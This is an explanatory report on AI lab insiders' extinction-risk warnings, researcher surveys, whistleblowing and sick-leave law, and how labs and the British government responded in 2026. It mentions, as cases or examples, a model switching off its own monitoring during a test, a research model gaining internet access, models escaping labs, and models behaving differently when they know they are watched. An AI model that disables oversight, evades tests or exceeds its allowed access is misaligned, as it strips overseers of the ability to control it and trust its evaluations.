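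Insiders have also underestimated how fast AI would progress. Stephanie Chan, who signed Pacing the Frontier, wrote that the speed of progress had surprised her every few months in recent years, even though she kept revising her predictions.

In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026) accepts that AI systems can already improve parts of how they learn, including their training algorithms. But he argues that people still set the objectives and direct the work, and that nobody has explained how such a process could produce new concepts and sustain itself. Coxon agreed that researchers still had to supply ideas and direction, but expected a later generation of models to do without them. The two men disagree less about present systems than about the next few years. Klainerman also has a stake, since he is defending his own profession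 against predictions that machines will replace it.

### What the probabilities refer to

The most widely quoted figures from lab researchers do not all measure the same thing.

| Person | Estimate | Outcome | Time span |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Above 10% | AI kills all humans | The next decade |
| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | At least 10% | Human extinction | None reported |
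| Josh Engels, formerly Google DeepMind | Above 20% | Loss of control of AI | None reported |

Engels is not necessarily more pessimistic than Hubinger, because people could lose control of AI and survive. The time span also matters. If the risk stayed at 10% per decade, it would reach about 41% over 50 years, so someone who puts the risk at 10% for all time is far more optimistic than someone who puts it at 10% for the next ten years.

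Two people can also give the same figure for different reasons. The website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies points out that some people give a high probability because they think the world cannot prevent a catastrophe, while others do so because they think it can but won't. In the second case, the figure is partly a warning about what will happen if governments do nothing.

Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", according to Chivers (2026) in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*. Even a rough number would have been more informative, because "meaningful" could mean 2% or 40%.

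Ball thought Hubinger had no basis for his number. Hubinger's post did not include a calculation, so it is best to read "above 10%" as a statement of how worried he is. Other experts have seen much of the same public evidence and reached very different conclusions. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from below 0.01%, by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. It warns that the people on the list define "doom" differently, but this alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

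### Surveys of AI researchers

Surveys can include people who never post about AI, though the answers depend heavily on who replies and what the question is. In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues invited 99,516 people who had written AI papers to take the survey that Responsible AI UK summarised. Their reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who began the questionnaire. They analysed 4,260 responses, about 4% of those invited. Asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?", 3% named existential risk and another 4% named alignment and control. Asked separately about benefits and risks, 87% thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

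The research group AI Impacts got a more alarming result in 2023. It surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, of whom 1,321 gave a probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. At least half said 5% or less, and a minority with much higher estimates raised the mean.

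The two results are compatible, since a researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5% may still worry most about fraud. Each team may also have chosen a question that suited its interests. O'Donovan and colleagues point out that the organisation behind the 2023 survey focuses on existential risk. Ball mentions that Jack Stilgoe, one of those colleagues, has argued that talk of existential threats may create a smokescreen for real dangers.

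Tim van Erven, a participant in the 2023 survey and one of its critics, said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that it encouraged "baseless speculation" about extinction without specifying how it would happen. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that four versions of the question gave similar answers, with a median of 5% for three and 10% for the fourth.

A difference between 5% and 10% may not mean much. In the group's 2022 survey, the median estimate was 5% for extinction from AI in general but 10% for extinction because people failed to control AI (Grace 2022). Extinction through loss of control is one kind of extinction from AI, so it cannot be more likely. Different people answered the two questions, and many probably had only a rough figure in mind.

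In June 2026, the University of Queensland (2026) publicised a study in which experts assessed 24 categories of AI risk. They judged five more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe even if governments and companies took practical precautions over the next five years. But "catastrophe" included financial harm and authoritarian takeover as well as physical harm. According to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), almost all the 272 experts had worked on AI risk for at least two years, so selection bias is again a problem. Only nine said they worked at frontier AI companies.

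In November, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. This suggests that unease extends well beyond the people who resigned. However, a researcher might want a slowdown to protect jobs or prevent cyberattacks, so the result does not show how many expect extinction.

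These surveys put Hubinger, Nanda and Engels among the more worried people in their field. They do not show whether lab staff are more worried because of what they have seen or because of who takes such jobs. To find out, researchers would need to ask new recruits for their estimates before they saw any unreleased models, and again a year later. Even the median of 5% is not reassuring. Neil Thompson of MIT said people in nuclear power or aviation would treat risks above 10% as intolerable, and most would presumably say the same of a 5% chance of extinction.

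### How much a frightened insider should change a reader's mind

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows what the objections have in common. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that the danger from AI is large and a 90% chance that it is small, which gives odds of 1 to 9. She then meets a randomly chosen lab researcher, who turns out to be frightened.

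To account for insiders' fear, a reader can multiply her odds that the danger is large by the share of researchers who would be frightened if it were large, divided by the share who would be frightened if it were small. If the first share is 60%, a figure invented for illustration, the result depends on the second.

| Share frightened if the danger is small | Ratio | New odds | New probability of large danger |
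|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 1.1 | 1.1 to 9 | 11% |
| 30% | 2 | 2 to 9 | 18% |
| 6% | 10 | 10 to 9 | 53% |

If frightened people seek out these jobs, or colleagues frighten one another, many researchers will be afraid even when the danger is small. The ratio will be close to 1, and the reader should barely change her mind. The same is true if people pretend to be frightened as marketing. But these objections do not make fear a sign of safety. If researchers would be equally frightened whether the danger was large or small, her estimate stays at 10%.

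The reader heard of Coxon, however, because he was frightened and said so. Even if only 1% of Anthropic's roughly 5,500 employees were frightened, that would be 55 people, and at least one would probably speak out eventually, whether the danger was large or small. One frightened insider is therefore very weak evidence of danger. The share of staff who are frightened would be much better evidence.

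More witnesses add evidence only if they formed their views separately. With a ratio of 2, a second independent witness would raise the reader's estimate from 18% to 31%, and ten would raise it above 99%. Agreement among ten colleagues from one team should not make her nearly certain. If nine of them got their fear from the tenth, she has in effect heard from one witness, and her estimate should stay at 18%.

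A researcher's calm is also evidence. With the figures in the middle row, 40% of researchers would be calm if the danger were large and 70% if it were small, so if she met a researcher at random and found them calm, her estimate should fall to about 6%. But she seldom hears from calm researchers, and she cannot assume that everyone who keeps quiet is calm.

A specific report that others can check is less vulnerable to these problems. If an evaluator says that a model switched off its own monitoring during a test, and publishes the logs, readers can ask how likely a safe model would be to produce them. The answer hardly depends on whether the evaluator was already afraid of AI when she took the job.

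## What contracts and the law allow a worried or ill employee

An evaluator who finds logs of a model switching off its own monitoring cannot simply publish them, because they are official information if she works for AISI and probably a trade secret if she works for a lab. If the discovery makes her ill, she can take time off, but how much she can afford depends on where she works.

### Sick leave in Britain

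British employers have a legal duty to protect staff from stress at work. HSE's *Work-related stress and the law* advises them to identify what could cause it and who may be affected, then reduce the risk, for example by adjusting workloads. HSE's *What are the Management Standards?* covers six areas: demands, control, support, relationships, people's roles and how managers handle change. Employers can use another method, but HSE accepts the Standards as sufficient if they are followed correctly.

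AISI had obvious risks in at least three of these areas in 2026: demands, control and change. A written risk assessment would show whether managers had recognised the testing schedule as a hazard before the newspaper reported on it. Anyone can request one under the Freedom of Information Act, though officials could withhold details that identify staff.

Suppose an evaluator in the UK is sleeping badly after months of weekend testing and needs six weeks off. She can certify her own illness for the first seven days. After that she needs a fit note signed by a doctor, nurse, pharmacist, physiotherapist or occupational therapist. The signer can declare her unfit for work or suggest changes, such as shorter hours, that would let her return sooner. If the signer gives stress at work as the cause, that is mostly based on her own account, because the signer has not seen her workplace. A fit note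 is therefore good evidence of illness but much weaker evidence of its cause.

Recent recruits to the civil service typically get one month of sick leave on full pay and one on half pay in their first year, rising in stages to five months of each. If the evaluator took six weeks off sick in her first year, she would receive about £9,900 of her usual £11,500. From her second year, she would lose nothing. Statutory sick pay, the legal minimum, would come to less than £800 for the same six weeks.

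### Medical leave in California

If a researcher at a Californian lab falls ill in the same way, separate rules cover her job and her pay. State law lets her take up to 12 weeks of medical leave in a year and return to her job, but only if she has worked for the company for at least 12 months. Someone who fell ill after four months, the length of Coxon's time at Anthropic, would have to rely on disability law, which can require an employer to grant leave as a reasonable accommodation. In either case, she would need a medical certificate but would not have to tell her employer the diagnosis.

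Her employer does not have to pay her during medical leave. After a one-week wait, California's disability insurance replaces part of her wages, up to a little over $1,700 a week in 2026. If she earns $400,000 a year, she would get roughly $9,000 for six weeks of leave, compared with her normal pay of $46,000. Many technology companies top up the state's payments, and the labs can easily afford to.

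She could also claim workers' compensation, the state's insurance scheme for injuries at work. For a psychiatric injury, she would normally need to have worked for the employer for six months and to prove that actual events at work were the main cause. An exhausting launch schedule might qualify. Fear of a future model probably would not, unless she could link it to something that happened in the job.

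The difference in sick pay may help explain why the reported leave was at AISI. An evaluator there can take six weeks off with little or no loss of pay, while a researcher in California could lose four-fifths of her salary if her employer adds nothing to her state benefit. Lab staff usually have more savings, which makes leave easier to afford. Even so, a person who would take leave at AISI might, if equally ill at a lab, keep working or resign.

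### Speaking out in Britain

British whistleblowing law has no special rules for AI. The Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 protects workers from punishment for reporting certain kinds of wrongdoing or danger, if they reasonably believe the report is in the public interest. These include danger to anyone's health or safety, so a worker can be protected even if nobody has broken a law. The law covers most civil servants and Google DeepMind's employees in London.

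However, the danger must already exist or be likely. In *Kraus v Penna* (2003), an appeal tribunal interpreted "likely" as at least probable, though that case was about a breach of legal duty. On that reading, someone who puts the risk of extinction at 10%, close to Hubinger's estimate, could not call it likely. They could still argue that a one-in-ten chance of death is a danger now, just as a badly maintained aircraft is dangerous before it crashes. British law may therefore protect employees who fear a future catastrophe, but they would be taking a risk by relying on it.

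Workers have the strongest protection when they raise a concern with their employer. They can also go to certain regulators, but Britain has none for frontier AI. Workers who go to the press are protected only if they believe the information is substantially true, act reasonably and don't do it for personal gain. Unless the matter is exceptionally serious, they must also have raised the concern elsewhere first or have good reason to fear reprisals or a cover-up.

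AISI's civil servants are also bound by the Civil Service Code, which forbids them to disclose official information without authority, even after they leave. They can take a concern to a manager or a nominated officer, and then to the Civil Service Commission. The Official Secrets Act 1989 makes some disclosures a crime, including damaging disclosures about defence and disclosures likely to help someone commit an offence. Disclosing a working method for getting past a model's safeguards could count as helping someone commit an offence. The act has no public interest defence, and whistleblowing law does not protect a disclosure that is itself a crime.

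The Code's ban is broad enough that it may cover telling a journalist that colleagues are exhausted as well as leaking a dangerous technique, though the two are very different.

### AI whistleblower laws in the United States and the EU

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the text on FindLaw, it bars developers of frontier models from punishing certain employees who report a "specific and substantial danger" arising from a catastrophic risk. These employees can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, their own managers or colleagues with the power to investigate. They need only reasonable cause to believe that the danger exists, even if nobody has broken a law.

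The definition of catastrophic risk narrows this protection considerably. According to FindLaw, it covers only a foreseeable chance that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The risk must also involve the model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, acting without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or serious crime, or escaping its developer's or user's control. Extinction caused by an uncontrollable AI clearly fits, but the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that a cyberattack directed by a person does not, however many people it harms.

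This protection applies only to "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Benton, who led a safety team, would probably have qualified at Anthropic, but Coxon, who worked on pretraining, might not have. The Institute for Law & AI thinks courts may have to decide who is covered. The law does not protect contractors or outside evaluators, such as METR's staff, if a company punishes them for a report.

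California protects every employee who reports a breach of the law, and SB 53 added new duties for large developers. They must follow their own published safety frameworks, report serious incidents and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. A pretraining researcher who caught the company lying about a test could safely tell the attorney general, even if the law didn't protect the researcher for giving a general warning about the next model.

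If a covered employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove that it would have dismissed them anyway. The employee can sue for damages, but the state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, a trivial sum for a company with more than $500 million in revenue.

The section of California's SB 53 that lists who may receive a protected warning does not include the public or the press, so a researcher who posted a warning on X would have no protection under that section. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* nevertheless describes the law as protecting covered employees who warn the public.

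Some lawyers think that older American law already covers such fears. Stephen Kohn, who represents whistleblowers, argued in 2024 that about 45 states limit dismissals that violate public policy. Whistleblower Network News' *Open Letter from OpenAI Employees Highlights Concerns Around Oversight* quotes him as saying that these limits should protect a developer with "a valid concern that something could have a catastrophic impact". An employee would have to lose their job and go to court to find out whether Kohn is right.

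No federal law specifically covers AI whistleblowers. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), introduced that May with support from both parties, would protect people who report security failures in AI as well as violations. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* describes the bill as a response to restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements, and reports that 22 groups have backed it. In June 2026, LegisLetter's *S. 1792* still listed no action since the Senate sent the bill to committee on the day it was introduced. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in January 2027.

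Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act has extended the EU's general whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of the act. This protection covers reports of breaches they reasonably expect as well as those that have happened, but not fears that involve no breach.

| Law in force | If nobody has broken a law | If the employee goes to the press |
|---|---|---|
| UK whistleblowing law | Possible protection, as a danger to health or safety | Protection under strict conditions |
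| California's SB 53 | Protection for some safety staff, above a high threshold | None under SB 53 |
| EU AI Act | None, unless a breach seems likely | Protection in limited cases |

According to The Information, OpenAI, Anthropic and others lobbied against laws that contained some of these protections, arguing that they could expose trade secrets.

### Vesting and the 2024 dispute at OpenAI

Staff at frontier labs receive much of their pay in shares that vest in stages. Technology companies commonly spread a grant over four years, with no shares vesting until the end of the first year, though Anthropic had a shorter initial wait when Coxon left. If a researcher has a $4 million grant that vests evenly over four years and leaves after 18 months, they keep $1.5 million and lose $2.5 million. Dismissal has the same effect, so an employee who expects retaliation risks losing their unvested shares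 as well as their salary.

In May 2024, Vox revealed that OpenAI had required departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement (a promise not to criticise the company) to keep their vested shares, which are supposed to be safe. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* quotes a clause obliging them to keep the terms confidential "now and forever". Another clause made them liable for any damages OpenAI might incur if they broke the agreement. A former employee who had signed could therefore neither criticise OpenAI nor explain their silence, so outsiders could not have distinguished them from someone with no complaints.

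According to Futurism, OpenAI told Vox that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. That may be true, but a threat the company never carries out, as in Kokotajlo's case, can still keep people quiet.

In July 2024, insiders complained that OpenAI's agreements also appeared to require permission before staff could raise concerns with regulators. OpenAI denied ever trying to prevent such reports and published its whistleblower policy a few months later. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* raised the question of how much of the policy was public relations.

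Anthropic had also used non-disparagement agreements. McCandlish, a co-founder, wrote that the company had never tied them to vested equity and that anyone who had signed one was free to say so. Anthropic would still honour its existing obligations, including those in mutual agreements, where both sides promise not to criticise each other.

### The "right to warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower law was inadequate because it focused on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They also said that companies knew things about their systems that the public did not, and that confidentiality agreements stopped staff from sharing them.

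The signatories asked companies for four commitments. They asked companies not to use non-disparagement agreements to suppress criticism about risk, to set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and to let staff raise concerns in public as long as they protected trade secrets. The fourth and most far-reaching request was that companies not punish people who published confidential information about risks after other routes had failed, though the signatories accepted that staff should first try a suitable anonymous process if one existed.

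Of the seven signatories who gave their names, only Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind still worked at a frontier lab. All four current OpenAI employees signed anonymously. On the July 2026 letter, which OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed, about three-quarters of first-day signatories gave their names.

### What the labs promise now

OpenAI has accepted part of what the signatories wanted. Its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), dated 12 January, defines a safety concern as any good-faith worry that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, third parties or society. An employee does not have to allege that anyone broke a rule. OpenAI promises not to retaliate, provides an anonymous line, and lets staff approach outside authorities without telling the company first.

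The policy gives staff less freedom to approach journalists. It lists leaking confidential information to the media as misconduct, and OpenAI (2026) wrote in a separate statement that confidentiality agreements still prohibit current and former staff from revealing trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures. Its appendix for Europe adds that EU law may protect staff who go public if the authorities fail to act or the danger is imminent or manifest, though a catastrophe several years away would be hard to call imminent.

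OpenAI formally investigates reports of misconduct, but not safety concerns. For safety concerns, its compliance team consults experts and may conclude that the right people have already considered the decision in question. That process could catch a test result that managers had missed, but it would be less useful to someone like David Robinson, who objected to the company's whole way of working.

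OpenAI said in a survey published in the Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing policies* (2025) that it no longer had non-disparagement clauses in employment or exit agreements, except where it and an employee had agreed not to criticise each other. Its confidentiality clauses could still restrict some public disclosures.

Anthropic goes further in protecting criticism. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, as revised on 8 July 2026, rules out non-disparagement terms that could discourage people from raising safety concerns in public. Anyone who signs a non-disparagement clause may reveal that it exists. Staff can anonymously report breaches of the policy, and the board receives updates every quarter. Zarkesh's complaint that Anthropic had become too reluctant to fall behind was not about a breach. An employee could raise it in Anthropic's general forum for suggesting safety improvements,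 but executives would not have to change course.

Google DeepMind publishes less about its policies. Its staff come under Alphabet's *Google Code of Conduct*, which lets them report suspected violations through a helpline and breaches of the law to a government agency. Alphabet's *Code of Conduct* forbids retaliation. In 2025 Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that its whistleblowing policy also covered credible safety concerns, including loss of control, even when no specific policy had been broken. The relevant policies are internal, so outsiders cannot check the wording.

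The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of AI, found in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) that only Anthropic and OpenAI, out of nine companies, had published a whistleblower policy. Its reviewers thought the records of OpenAI and Google DeepMind did not match their policies, citing an alleged dismissal at OpenAI and complaints of retaliation at Google DeepMind. OpenAI disputes the account of the dismissal.

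A published policy may also be hard to enforce. Most American technology staff work "at will", meaning their employer can dismiss them for almost any lawful reason. AIWI, a non-profit that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, warns that internal policies do not usually create legally enforceable rights. It also cites research that in more than 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws, the whistleblower had first reported internally. Most whistleblowers probably report internally first, so the figure does not prove that doing so is more dangerous.

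### Who speaks, and when

These rules leave employees freer to share opinions than evidence. Coxon could tell the public that he was frightened of Anthropic's next models, but he could have been sued for publishing the data behind that fear. An insider who gives only a general warning may therefore have specific evidence that he can't safely publish.

Money and immigration rules affect how freely employees can speak. An engineer with vested shares and a permanent right to live in the United States can resign and publish an essay the same day. After resigning, a colleague on an H-1B work visa normally has at most 60 days to find another sponsor or leave the country, and so may prefer to leave quietly and stay on good terms with possible employers. Others may wait for their next shares to vest before speaking, so a warning could appear months after the concern arose.

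An employee who stays silent may be content, but may also be bound by a contract, waiting for shares or afraid of dismissal. Movchan Agency's 82% figure is consistent with this, but it is not very reliable. Many employees may have nothing to report, so silence does not prove hidden fear.

People who left OpenAI before the 2024 dispute often believed they would lose their shares if they criticised the company. Those who left in 2026 had more freedom to criticise it. Looser contracts, rather than greater fear, may therefore explain some of the increase in public warnings between those years.

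## What companies and governments did after the warnings

Jacob Coxon published his warning on 8 September 2026, and the Financial Times reported on burnout at AISI two weeks later. By early December, OpenAI had paused its most advanced training for 11 days, six companies had signed an accord with the White House, and Andy Burnham had told MPs that people must stay in control of AI. Several of these steps had causes other than the staff's distress, and some of the thinking behind them predated Coxon's post.

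### Public attention

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, discussed the reaction in its newsletter a week after Coxon's post. *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that public attention to AI risk surged after the post and grew further when the heads of frontier labs called for a slowdown. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described an "online panic" among people who had just discovered that AI researchers routinely estimate the chance of human extinction. Politicians of both parties responded within about two days. Fortune noted that this had not happened after four earlier warnings. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell".

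The post very probably set off the surge, because the surge began so soon afterwards. But attention had been growing for months. *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, a write-up of surveys by the Existential Risk Observatory, reports that about a third of Americans already knew of the idea that AI could threaten humanity's existence. It suggests that awareness was rising faster than in the previous two years, perhaps because of quicker progress in AI and the summer's incidents, but cautions that there were few data points. Coxon may have reached so many people partly because those incidents had made his warning easier to believe.

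It is hard to tell whether Coxon changed anyone's mind. In October 2025, 53% of the 1,770 American adults YouGov surveyed said AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). A week after Coxon's post, The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two-thirds of Americans saw such a risk. At the end of the month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival.

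The pollsters asked different questions, so the apparent steady rise in those figures may not reflect a change in opinion. People can be concerned about something they consider unlikely.

YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* gives a better comparison over time. The share of American liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. Conservatives could read the same warnings in September, so if the warnings had changed many minds, the conservative figure should probably have risen too, unless it had fallen before then. The increase among liberals may have more to do with party politics than with any resignation. In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* also reported growing worry that month.

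The public's worries also differ from Coxon's. A computer scientist at Quinnipiac said Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humans. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that most wanted to slow development rather than stop it. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies.

The subject was already in the news when the Financial Times article appeared, so these polls cannot show its effect separately from that of Coxon's post. The article probably added little to public fear of AI, since its new information was about the people who test AI.

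### What the companies did

Within a week of Coxon's post, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for control over the pace of frontier AI. Liu reported that Amodei expected that swarms of AI agents could take over much of the complex work on the internet within six to twelve months, and that he wanted stricter safeguards before then. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, who both run rival labs, publicly agreed.

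Coxon cannot have given Amodei the idea. Anthropic had called in June for the "option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*, and Amodei had signed the staff letter in July. PBS also mentioned that Anthropic had recently promised to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". The resignation may still have affected when Amodei spoke and how his rivals responded. Altman and Musk had more to gain from agreeing with a competitor once millions of people were asking why the labs were racing.

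Their agreement did not commit any of them to act. Each of the three could sincerely want a slower pace and still wait for the others to slow down first, which is the problem lab staff had described in July.

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November, attributes the pause to a research model gaining limited internet access, not to the resignations. The pause began two days before the Financial Times article, so the article cannot have caused it. On 18 August, three weeks before Coxon's post, OpenAI had also announced a two-week pause in some of its training. Public scrutiny in September might have made managers quicker to stop, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

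After the pause, OpenAI resumed frontier training without live internet access. The company said a central system could now stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. These measures address the kind of failure that frightened many researchers over the summer, and may have reassured some of them.

The Center for AI Safety (2026) reported in late September that AI companies were discussing whether to audit one another. A rival lab's engineers would know where to look for problems, but they would also have a commercial interest in what they found. Companies would have to protect their secrets from competitors, which could limit what the auditors saw. In mid-October, the Center reported that six companies had signed the White House accord.

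Independent evaluators have a similar difficulty. In November, Liam Byrne told Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence an evaluator had published about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Anthropic may have had good reasons, such as protecting trade secrets or details that would help an attacker, but the public cannot judge them without seeing what it removed.

In *Personal Statement on AI Risk*, an OpenAI researcher who has worked on AI for more than 15 years welcomed the lab leaders' proposals for outside oversight but did not think a slower pace would be enough. Models increasingly recognise when people are watching them, as Coxon had also said, so tests may give little idea of what a model would do if it believed nobody could stop it. If this is right, evaluators would need to use some of the extra time from a slowdown to find other ways to check what a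 model has learned.

### The British government before the letter

Burnham faced questions about extinction soon after Coxon resigned. He acknowledged "risks to national security" in the Commons, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, asked him about an earlier Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI. So AISI apparently had trouble getting at least one model before the wider gap in access began in late September.

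In a published letter, a UK parliamentary committee asked whether voluntary commitments from frontier AI companies were still sufficient after the attack on Hugging Face, and whether the government was considering new legal requirements.

Burnham committed to security standards for frontier AI on the same day that the article about AISI's staff appeared, so officials must have prepared the commitment beforehand. Coxon's post could have influenced them, but the article almost certainly did not.

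Other governments were moving in the same direction. By 28 September a group of heads of state had issued a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. Brakel (2026), who directs policy at the Future of Life Institute, responded on its behalf in *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self-improvement*. The United States and China had also begun a dialogue on AI by the end of the month.

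### The directors' letter

On 29 November, AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, sent Burnham a four-page letter about the risks of advanced AI. They warned that AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it, though they stressed their uncertainty. Burnham asked AISI to publish the letter the next day, and its publication put on the public record a warning that had previously come from resigning researchers and anonymous staff.

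Their most concrete evidence was about hacking. *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that by February the length of cyber tasks AI could complete alone was doubling in under five months, down from the eight months AISI had once found, and that the strongest models released since then were improving even faster.

News coverage made the letter sound more definite than the passages Burnham read out. The Straits Times quoted AISI as saying that the prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". In the transcript Byrne published, Burnham said those words himself after he finished quoting the letter. The passage he had just read said it was "highly uncertain" how far the process would go.

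Burnham said he was speaking up after talking to AISI, other leaders and the main AI labs, including Anthropic. He had concluded that intervention was needed because "even they are becoming worried". He had spoken to Amodei and to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind two days earlier. His evidence from outside the labs was that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined, and that a recent attack had forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline.

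Worry inside the AI industry therefore influenced the government, but Burnham described hearing it from people at the top. Their staff may well have influenced them first. AISI's directors, for example, depend on their evaluators to tell them what models can do. The evaluators' findings would then be part of the reason the government changed its approach, whether or not any evaluator was ill.

#### What Burnham announced

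Burnham set out four principles, which the Prime Minister's Office called guardrails. The first three were that people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, that developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, and that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. He told the MPs that such experts might work inside the labs. The fourth was that AI should benefit the public and be kept from people who would misuse it.

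Burnham also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and said he wanted the G20 countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's presidency in 2027. He asked the companies to be transparent and offered AISI's help with independent evaluation. None of this gave AISI the power to stop a release, so the arrangement still depended on the companies' cooperation.

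The government's recent Budget had provided another £500 million for AI-powered cyber defences, testing frontier AI, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. The announcement does not give AISI's share, which may be small if most of the money goes to defending hospitals and councils.

### Whether the warnings caused these steps

The evidence for a connection is strongest for public attention and much weaker for the decisions that companies and governments made later.

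| Step | Date in 2026 | Evidence of a link to the September warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Surge in public attention | From 8 September | Strong for Coxon's post, because of the timing |
| Lab leaders' calls for a slower pace | By mid-September | Close timing, though Anthropic had raised the idea in June |
| OpenAI's pause | 20 September to 1 October | None in OpenAI's explanation |
| Britain's commitment to standards | 22 September | Possible for Coxon's post, very unlikely for the article |
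| White House accord | By mid-October | Timing only |
| AISI's letter and Burnham's response | 29–30 November | Indirect, through worried lab leaders |

The summer's incidents probably contributed to both the resignations and the official response. Coxon, Benton and Engels all became more worried after the incidents or found support for their arguments in them, and MPs asked ministers about them. Even if none of the three had resigned, companies would have had to improve their security, and governments would have had reason to ask whether voluntary promises were enough.

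Politicians had other reasons to act. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* described nationwide protests against American data centres in July. In November, candidates who backed AI regulation did well in the midterm elections, according to the AI Safety Newsletter (2026). Some voters may have been thinking of Coxon, but others were thinking about cheaper electricity or their own jobs.

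Coxon may still have changed the timing. Frightened voters might lead a government to act sooner than it otherwise would, and an executive may find it easier to propose a slowdown when rivals face the same questions. To measure that effect, researchers would need to know what ministers and executives were planning in early September, before his post.

### What changed for the staff

Neither AISI nor any of the three companies appears to have announced counselling, lighter schedules or new ways to raise concerns in response to the report. The whistleblowing policies at OpenAI and Anthropic date from earlier in the year. Employers may have helped staff privately, which would be a normal way to deal with illness. Burnham's announcement in November contained nothing about the welfare of the people doing the testing, and no MP appears to have asked a parliamentary question about it after the article.

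AISI instead got more work. It had to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and Burnham offered its expertise to AI companies and other countries. Staff might take comfort that the prime minister had listened to their warning if fear about AI was the main source of strain, but his response could make the strain worse if the main source was overwork.

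More money would not immediately produce more evaluators. GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* describes slow security checks that can keep experts who have not lived in Britain for long out of classified discussions, and rigid promotion structures that frustrate staff. Standardised interview panels can also miss unusual technical talent. AISI has avoided some of these obstacles through exceptions to the normal hiring rules, but new recruits would still need time to learn the work.

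AISI also lost its full-time chief technology officer, Jade Leung. The day after the article appeared, the Cabinet Office announced that she would step back from that job and from her full-time role as the prime minister's AI adviser at the end of September, "due to personal circumstances". She stayed on as AISI's vice-chair and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford University. The Cabinet Office did not link her move to the newspaper's report, and officials had presumably arranged her new posts before it appeared. Her move should not count as another case of stress, but AISI still had to replace an experienced leader in an already difficult month.

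### Staying or leaving

While companies and governments worked out their response, worried researchers had to decide whether to stay at the labs. Benton and Engels thought they could do more from outside the labs. Engels said there were "no adults in the room" because everyone was caught up in competition and money. At METR, he planned to study how models pick up unwanted aims during training, whether existing remedies are adequate, and whether the industry is on track to solve the problem.

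A researcher who joins METR keeps some access to frontier models. Liu reports that METR has arrangements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta that let it test their strongest internal models and read the models' full reasoning. METR can also publish conclusions that a company employee might have to keep private. But it relies on the companies for that access and cannot change how they train their models.

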